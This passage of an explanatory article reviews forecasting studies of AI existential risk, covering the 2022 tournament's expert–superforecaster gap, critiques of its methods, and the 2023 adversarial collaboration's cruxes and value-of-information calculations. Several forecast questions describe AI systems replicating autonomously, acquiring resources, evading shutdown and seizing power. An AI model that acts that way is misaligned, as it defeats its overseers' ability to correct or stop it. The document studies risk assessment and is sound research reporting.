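| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Odds ratio | 12.7 | 8.1 |

The gap more than halved in percentage points but fell by only 18% in log odds. Karger, who had hoped it would narrow more, described it as roughly tenfold both before and after, and said that someone who cares only about ratios would see little convergence.

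The superforecasters' median also fell by about a quarter, away from the experts', whereas mutual persuasion would have raised it. Reassuring news might explain the fall, since it would lower everyone's estimate, and Karger suggested that growing attention to AI safety at the time may have played a part. If the same news had cut the experts' odds by the same proportion, the experts would have gone from 6% to 4.6%. Something else, possibly persuasion, would have to account for the rest of their fall to 3%.

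The convergence could also be due to chance. Karger said it was statistically significant (p < 0.05) if each forecast counts as independent, but he didn't put much weight on this. Teammates who have argued for weeks do not give independent forecasts, and the AI experts' final median comes from only 29 people.

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, raised this problem among others in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, its reviewers objected that the 2023 report did not measure how far forecasts depended on each other, that its confidence intervals did not capture the real uncertainty, and that it lacked proper statistical tests. They questioned how the organisers had combined forecasts, chosen experts and framed questions, and criticised the lack of training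 for participants. They also asked whether a display of "Prior Forecasts" had anchored people to the numbers shown, and whether the authors had allowed for the effect of dropout. The 2025 version discusses anchoring to public positions but adds no analysis of dropout.

The superforecasters' final median covers 88 people, but only 72 completed all four stages, so at least 16 of the forecasts came from people who did not finish. Including these forecasts keeps the median from shifting just because people left. But anyone who quit before the third stage never met the other camp, and their unchanged forecasts make the superforecasters look harder to persuade than they were.

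*The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and found that most still did not want to change their forecasts. Alexander himself responded to the published medians by lowering his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. In log odds, he moved between a seventh and a quarter of the way to the experts' 3%, a little less than people usually move towards an adviser's estimate in laboratory experiments. He also joked that the participants' refusal to defer to each other gave him permission not to defer to them.

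### What the camps disagreed about

The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for some risks but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Forecasters can estimate how often asteroids hit from a long record of past impacts. There is no such record for nuclear extinction, and the experts' median estimate for it was about 0.5%, compared with 0.07% for the superforecasters.

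The two groups were also fairly close on how quickly AI would improve. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts thought AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters said 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

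A survey after the tournament shows that little of the disagreement about extinction was about whether powerful AI would arrive. It asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that this assumption raised the probability of extinction from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The odds ratio between the two groups fell only from 9 to 6, though the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

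Despite this, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. Karger wondered whether the tournament had focused on the wrong kind of disagreement, since people whose estimates differ tenfold may still favour the same policies.

### Were they rational in the theorem's sense?

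Rationality alone need not have led participants to agree, although the institute's question about "rational forecasters" implies that it should have. The agreement theorems also require a common prior, and the tournament did not give participants one. The organisers selected people for their forecasting record or professional background, and neither implies a shared view of how likely a new technology is to destroy humanity.

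The participants also lacked common knowledge of rationality, and their recollections suggest that many doubted each other's competence. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A sceptical participant thought the worried camp's understanding of machine learning was superficial. Another participant recalled a teammate who said that an existential catastrophe could not happen unless God decided to end the world.

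Karger read the discussions as they happened and described one kind of unproductive exchange. An expert would base a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. That reply would be a mistake if it were common knowledge that everyone involved reasoned correctly, because Ord's estimate would then summarise whatever he knew. Without that common knowledge, the superforecaster had a fair point. In other, more productive exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate changed a forecast.

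So the failure to agree does not contradict the theory, but different priors alone don't explain why the estimates changed so little.

### Looking for confirmation

In the 2025 article, Karger and colleagues explain the result by dropping the assumption that participants reasoned like ideal Bayesians. They suggest that participants had limited reasoning ability and looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more when a wrong forecast was less likely to embarrass them. Embarrassment is less likely for distant dates because forecasters who are badly wrong about AI in 2024 will soon find out, but they will probably never learn if they were wrong about 2100.

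In the tournament, the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Both patterns fit the explanation, but the first would also appear if nobody were biased. People forecasting a test score two years ahead can extend the same trend, so they will give similar answers. Forecasts for 2100 depend more on each person's prior because there is much less to go on. Comparing the long-range forecasts of worried and unworried people is also somewhat circular. In the analysis that Karger described in the interview, the researchers sorted participants by their beliefs about AI risk and compared the top third with the bottom third, so these groups had to differ about the long run. The close similarity of their short-run forecasts is the informative result.

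If distant dates let people cling to their views, they should have converged more on questions that would soon have an answer. Checking this would be more telling, but Karger said that too few participants had given both early and late forecasts on the short-run questions to measure convergence from start to finish, and called this a flaw of the project.

Confirmation-seeking should affect sceptics too, since they won't be embarrassed by any outcome before 2100 either. The superforecasters' move away from the experts would be consistent with this. Karger and colleagues support their explanation with two patterns, but both concern only the worried side, so they don't show that sceptics weighed the arguments more fairly.

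### Predicting other people's forecasts

A worried forecaster who overestimates other people's worry may still be rational. Her own opinion is evidence of what informed people think, and before she has seen any other forecasts it may be the best she has. By the same reasoning, a sceptic should expect more scepticism from others than a worried forecaster would. But once either of them has seen a whole team's forecasts, she should give her own opinion much less weight as evidence of what others think.

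People who predicted the other participants' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk themselves. Hadshar compares the fifth of each group with the highest reciprocal scores to the group as a whole:

| Median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Whole group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

This may be a reason to believe the lower numbers, since there is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about events in the near future, and perhaps the same skill helps with the distant future. But the top fifth of AI experts was just five people. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring also came from predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small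 community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have predicted each other well because they already knew each other's views.

The link could also arise if everyone assumes that others think as they do. Suppose one participant puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.02%, and each predicts that both groups' medians will match their own estimate. The actual medians are 3% and 0.38%. If the organisers penalise the squared error in percentage points, the worried participant's penalty is about 75 times the sceptic's, although both made the same mistake. The medians are close to zero, so a sceptic who guesses too low can't be wrong by more than 3 points, while a very worried person can be wrong by 20 or more. Scoring errors in log odds would remove the sceptic's advantage and, in this example, reverse it.

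The true median should also have surprised participants who overestimated the other camp's worry. A worried expert who expected superforecasters to say 2% and found that they said 0.4% had a reason to lower her own estimate, but she could also conclude that they understood the subject even less than she had thought. To tell which response is right, she would need to know how the superforecasters arrived at their number.

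### Fatigue and written debate

Participants gave more practical explanations. The tournament lasted four months, and 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. One participant said that effort and incentives had faded by the time the two camps met, and that the later stages, unlike the first team stage, didn't require people to post on the forum. Another said that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion. Others thought the best discussions came late, which would make the dropout more damaging.

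It also left the superforecasters with few AI experts to talk to. If AI specialists dropped out at the same rate as other experts, about 16 of the 32 completed the tournament, compared with 72 superforecasters. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

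All discussion took place in writing on an online platform. One participant kept wanting to set up calls, and said he had never had a comment-thread conversation where both people learned something and changed their views. The organisers did not require calls, and nobody helped pairs who disagreed find the source of their disagreement. Karger accepted that the format may not have suited persuasion.

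Fatigue and comment threads probably made the debate worse, but they probably weren't the main reason the two camps continued to disagree. If fatigue were the main reason, the most active participants should have changed their minds much more than the rest. In its 2023 announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute said that few of them did. The comparison isn't perfect, since the people who argue most may have the firmest opinions. But the institute's 2023 follow-up with 22 participants, which concentrated on AI, also produced little convergence.

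### Who signed up

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI among the world's most serious risks. The organisers recruited partly through the movement's online forum, where *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited people to register and answer questions about their views on existential risk. In the year before the tournament, 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on such risks, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

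Experts from outside this community might have given lower estimates, but Karger pointed out that selection could work in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the risks weren't real and the experts were wrong. If all of these people had joined, the camps' initial forecasts might have been even further apart.

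Selection can explain the initial gap between experts and superforecasters more easily than the lack of movement in their forecasts. But it still gives each group a reason to discount the other's forecasts. Many experts may have learned about AI risk from the same books and friends, and superforecasters share habits of reasoning and often talk to each other.

### Writing down very small probabilities

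The gap between 3% and 0.38% may also partly reflect how people turn a feeling that something is very unlikely into a number. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public the same questions about extinction by 2100. Their medians were 2% for AI and 5% for all causes, each between the medians of the two camps. When the organisers asked again after showing them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, the medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

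That is a 600,000-fold drop for AI, without any new information about AI. In log odds, the drop is about five times the gap between the experts and the superforecasters before they met.

The lower numbers aren't necessarily better. When the organisers removed the least likely examples from the list in a later survey, several respondents picked the lowest probability listed. These respondents may have meant only that extinction from AI was as unlikely as anything they could imagine. Readers of the 2023 report pointed out that the second set of questions also asked for odds instead of percentages. This may have separately affected the answers, since people are used to hearing about lotteries in odds and elections in percentages.

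Knowing the probability of one event can help people estimate the probability of another. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of being killed by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000. There is no known figure for checking estimates of extinction from AI.

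When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the same thing with superforecasters or experts. Both groups are probably less easily swayed than the public, because superforecasters have practice with probabilities and many experts already had a number in mind. Both groups also answered the same questions, so wording alone can't explain why one gave higher numbers, unless they express doubt as percentages differently. Superforecasters may be more willing to write 0.1% where an expert with the same level of doubt writes 1%. In that case, arguing about AI would not have closed the whole gap, because part of it came from how the groups use percentages rather than from a disagreement about AI.

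### Scoring the first answers

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a count that presumably treats different dates and versions of the same question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups. Both had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
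|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes are closely related, because someone who had underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably have been wrong about all of them. If they count as one surprise, a reader who began with equal trust in both groups would now favour the experts by between two and four to one. If each outcome counts separately, the four ratios are multiplied together, and the reader would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

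The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them less wrong only about AI.

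Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. On these questions, participants would generally have been more accurate if they had moved their forecasts towards the group's.

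Forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about AI than the others. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This also weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of people who predicted other people's forecasts well, because that case assumed that they were better forecasters in general.

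The whole record therefore gave neither the worried experts nor the superforecasters a clear reason to defer to the other group. Their short-run forecasts hadn't differed enough, or in the right way, to test their disagreement. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have been much closer on when AGI would arrive, but the two groups mostly disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

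## The adversarial collaboration of 2023

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the camps would have moved closer if they had talked for longer, only about AI, and with people who could explain the risks well. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by having 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants debate for eight weeks. The two groups hardly converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

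In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree study their disagreement together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The participants in 2023 disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse to fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, lasting at least a million years.

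The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

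The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. Sceptics first read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Staff moderated about 35 of the calls.

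### How far the camps moved

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Odds ratio | 333 | 208 |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by 20% when measured in percentage points and by 8% in log odds. In log odds, the concerned group's median moved 5% of the way to the sceptics' starting point, and the sceptics' moved 3% of the way to the concerned group's. In laboratory experiments, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the advice they receive.

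Even this small convergence depends on using medians. The concerned group's mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, but the sceptics' mean also fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the gap between the means shrank by less than 2% in log odds.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. Many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their changes. Three of the six concerned participants, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the attention that governments and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4's recent release. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which could well have come from the debate. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that stopped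 short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

No comparison group followed the same news without meeting the other camp, so the news alone might have produced as much convergence.

### What an answer is worth to one forecaster

Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes. The institute turned 33 of the best into questions that participants forecast in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how likely they would consider catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the forecast each participant would give if the event didn't happen, since the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the participant's current forecast.

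The value of information measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer. If U is the catastrophe and C the crux, the following formula reproduces the study's published examples:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), with logarithms to base 10. D is the expected gain in logarithmic score from forecasting p instead of q when p is the right probability.

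In one of these examples, a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and otherwise lower it to 15.7%. The value to her of learning whether it does is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum.

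An alarming event can have no value as a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a package of the study's data and code, gives the example of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. One sceptic put the chance of such an attack at 15% and the chance of existential catastrophe at 3%. The second estimate would have stayed at 3% after an attack, so learning whether the attack would happen had zero value to that person.

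Rosenberg and colleagues mostly report values as a share of the maximum, because someone who forecasts 0.1% is already nearly certain and has little left to learn. Each person's most valuable question provided at least 5.3% of the maximum for half the concerned participants and at least 9.5% for half the sceptics. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because picking each person's best result from more than thirty quick forecasts tends to select errors that inflate the value.

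### What an answer does to a disagreement

The value of discrimination measures how much two people can expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. For forecasts a and b, the two gains add up to

J(a, b) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b).

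This is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so it combines the two usual scales. The value of discrimination is the current J minus its expected value after the answer:

value of discrimination = J now − [c × J if C happens + (1 − c) × J if it doesn't].

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it as the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive result means the two should disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative result means they should disagree more.

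The study's main example is a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael. The crux is whether evaluators will find a set of dangerous capabilities in AI models by the end of 2030.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
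| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22.2%. With natural logarithms, J is 1.135 now, 1.603 if the evaluators find the capabilities and 0.923 if they don't, so its expected value is 1.074. The crux therefore removes about 5.3% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant by the share of disagreement that this crux would remove, and Blake and Yael were in the middle.

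Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 percentage points by taking 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. But the forecasts in the table imply an expected gap of 21.7 points, so the reduction is closer to one point, or 4.6%. In log odds, the reduction is under 2%.

### Why no crux closed more of the gap

If two people agree on how likely a crux is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer together. Each person's possible future forecasts average to their current one, so when both assign the crux the same probability, the gap between them also averages to the current gap. If one answer would shrink the gap, the other must widen it by enough to compensate. The same holds for J.

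Any expected convergence therefore comes from a disagreement about the crux, which leaves one person more surprised than the other. Yael thinks evaluators have a 31.5% chance of finding the capabilities. At the compromise probability of 22.2%, her future forecasts average 21.9% instead of 22.9%, which accounts for the whole one-point reduction. Another pair, Flint and Riley, put the chance at 1% and 55%, and the same crux would be expected to remove 23% of their disagreement.

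A crux is powerful only if the camps expect very different things by 2030 and would change their minds a lot on learning who was right. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two invented people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic boom by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob 44%, so nearly all their disagreement would disappear once they knew whether the boom had happened.

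The actual camps disagreed about how likely the dangerous-capabilities finding was. The median sceptic gave it a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. But without such a finding, the concerned group's median forecast of AI risk would only fall to 22.8%. The sceptics could expect to move only a little, because someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or higher. Seven years of evidence may also be too little to settle what happens over the following seventy.

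In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people who knew of a question that would settle most of their dispute would probably already disagree less, and that better cruxes may exist. Participants considered only one event at a time, so the study didn't measure the combined effect of several surprises. Adding up the separate effects would give the wrong answer, because a world with one dangerous capability is more likely to have others.

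### The dangerous-capabilities crux

The crux that would reduce disagreement the most is whether ARC Evals or a similar project will conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR, tests AI models for catastrophic risks. This crux was the best for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The runner-up, whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without being asked, was best for seven.

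Under this wording, an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities. A model that copies itself in a test would not be enough, nor would an incident in which AI agents did serious damage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong also objected that the detailed criteria differ greatly in difficulty. The reader argued that one of them would take a team of human engineers for a frontier model that needs specialised hardware.

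Such a finding would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, to 1%, but the sceptics thought it very unlikely. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and the concerned group becomes a little less worried. Both camps would then lower their forecasts, by different amounts.

Concerned participants disagreed about whether a positive finding would be bad news. Some said it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others said it would show that evaluations worked well enough to catch such abilities in time, or that it would prompt governments to act. One sceptic argued that the models might barely pass, and that passing would not be evidence of harmful intent.

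### Each camp wanted different evidence

Other questions mattered to one camp and hardly at all to the other:

| Event by 2030 | Value to concerned group | Value to sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two great powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
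| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities (one-hour version) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The values are each group's median share of the maximum value of information. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

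This pattern follows from what each camp believed. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that AI would not seek power by default, so they wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seizing power. Concerned participants already expected dangerous AI and wanted to know whether anyone could control it. An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median would have stayed at 0.1%.

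Several popular topics had no informational value for the median person in either group, including whether the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment and whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year. Many participants thought 4% growth was neither very surprising nor clearly related to the risk.

The concerned group would have learned more from a much larger boom, with the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070, than from any event by 2030. Ten of the 22 participants would have become more worried after such a boom, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The concerned group gave the boom a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, yet finding out whether it happened would be expected to widen the disagreement between a typical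 pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic.

### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

For both groups, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their forecast. The answer was expected to widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%, more than the answer to any other question, because the researchers would probably not change their minds, which would make the concerned participants slightly more worried.

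The sceptics' best question was whether the median estimate of extinction from AI among superforecasters, the people they trusted most, would rise from about 0.4% to at least 5% by 2030. The question was partly about themselves, since nine of them were superforecasters. If the estimate did rise that far, the median sceptic would still put the risk at only 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating their peers' changes of mind as a sign of important new evidence, and not simply planning to follow the group, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. If this interpretation is right, participants had reason to respond more to changes in their peers' forecasts than to the forecasts themselves, because they already knew roughly what their peers believed.

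This also suggests that forecasters would learn more from seeing each camp's median over time than from seeing one combined median. The combined median can fall because alignment researchers have become less worried or because more superforecasters have joined the panel, and only the first reason would matter to a concerned participant.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the dispute. People might not have engaged with or understood the other side, they might expect different things by 2030, they might expect different things in the longer term, or they might have different worldviews that go beyond AI. The weak cruxes are evidence against the 2030 explanation, at least for the questions the study tried.

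To test participants' understanding, the institute asked them for the three best arguments on each side. The answers overlapped a good deal. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be hard to kill everyone and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that the other side saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and worried that competition would make AI companies careless.

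The report describes this as moderate evidence against a failure to understand in its results section, but as strong evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out one of that group's main arguments, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The institute also never asked participants whether they felt the other side understood them, though some volunteered that it didn't. Having each camp grade the other's summary of its views would have been a stricter test.

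Still, the sceptics had now heard the arguments at length, many for a second time. Field's survey had left open whether learning the arguments makes people worry, but eighty hours of work did not have that effect on these sceptics.

### The same harm at different times

Both camps thought AI would probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

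In interviews and written comments, sceptics said they expected a long delay because a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to gain power over the world, and that these would take longer to develop than cognitive ones. The median sceptic saw a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

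A survey of long-term outcomes found what looks like near-agreement on severe harm from AI. It counted extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10:

| When the harm happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

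Over the whole period, the concerned group gives severe harm a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups see similar total risk and disagree mostly about when it will occur.

However, most of the agreement comes from counting more kinds of harm. At the end of the project, the odds ratio between the camps was 208 for existential catastrophe by 2100 and about 6.5 for the wider set of harms by the same date. Extending the period for the wider set to a thousand years lowers the ratio to 1.6. In log odds, the wider definition accounts for about 70% of the narrowing and the longer period for the rest.

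The two groups also worried about different harms. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being. The groups still disagreed widely when the institute asked about an outcome short of extinction, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group said 32% and the sceptics 1%.

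### Habits of reasoning

The fourth explanation is that the camps reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which sceptics distrusted.

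Both camps also argued that long chains of specific events are unlikely, but applied this to different outcomes. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. Someone who gives each of five independent steps an even chance gets a 3% risk of extinction if extinction requires all five, and a 97% risk if survival requires all five. Most of the disagreement then comes from which outcome a person treats as the default, and further facts about any one step do little to change that.

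This explanation fits the failure to find good cruxes, but the evidence for it is mainly what participants wrote and said about AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the concerned group's preference for theoretical arguments is a worldview only if it extends to other subjects, and that otherwise it may be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence favors the opposite forecast. Asking the same people to forecast several unrelated long-run questions would help distinguish these possibilities, and the institute has proposed studying whether the difference persists in other debates.

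A third reader went further, arguing that if a complicated argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of such arguments. The reader would have thought differently if the superforecasters had moved to even 1% or 2%. This is a reasonable challenge to the concerned group, but the superforecasters earned their records on short-run questions, and they did worse than the experts on the tournament's first resolved questions about AI.

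### Small groups picked for disagreement

The study's most obvious weakness is its size. With 11 people in each group, one person can shift the median. One concerned participant went from 25% to 20% because policy makers were taking the risk more seriously than expected, and the group's median also went from 25% to 20%. The individual forecasts are more informative than the median. If people were equally likely to move up or down, six out of six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. But this shows only that something lowered the concerned group's forecasts, and it could have been the news.

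The institute kept the groups small so that people could work closely together. It got the long conversations it wanted, but most of the cruxes are too close together to rank reliably with so few forecasts.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the initial gap between them doesn't measure how far apart specialists and superforecasters are in general. The sceptics had also been through the tournament and their forecasts were still below 1%, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Choosing them makes sense for finding out why informed people disagree, but people new to the subject might have changed their forecasts more.

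It is not unusual for participants' beliefs to stay the same in an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Many of them had at least run experiments together, whereas the 2023 participants could only exchange arguments about events that had not happened.

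The crux results depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and there are signs that they don't. One question asked about two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030, and more thought reversed the concerned group's answer. In the ten-minute version, the group's median forecast rose to 37% if this happened. When participants spent about an hour on the question, it was 17%, below their starting forecast. They may have concluded that such disasters would provoke a strong response.

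Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. Within the same two months, three of them lowered their forecasts because policy makers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

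## Prediction markets and public forecasting platforms

Traders on a prediction market only decide whether to buy or sell at the current price, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration had to state a probability. The price of a contract that pays $1 can settle at 10.5 cents, which outsiders will read as a 10.5% chance, while some of the traders behind it still put the chance at 20% and others at 1%. Their beliefs can remain this far apart even though traders who ignore good information lose money, which might lead one to expect more convergence here than elsewhere.

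### Two traders and one price

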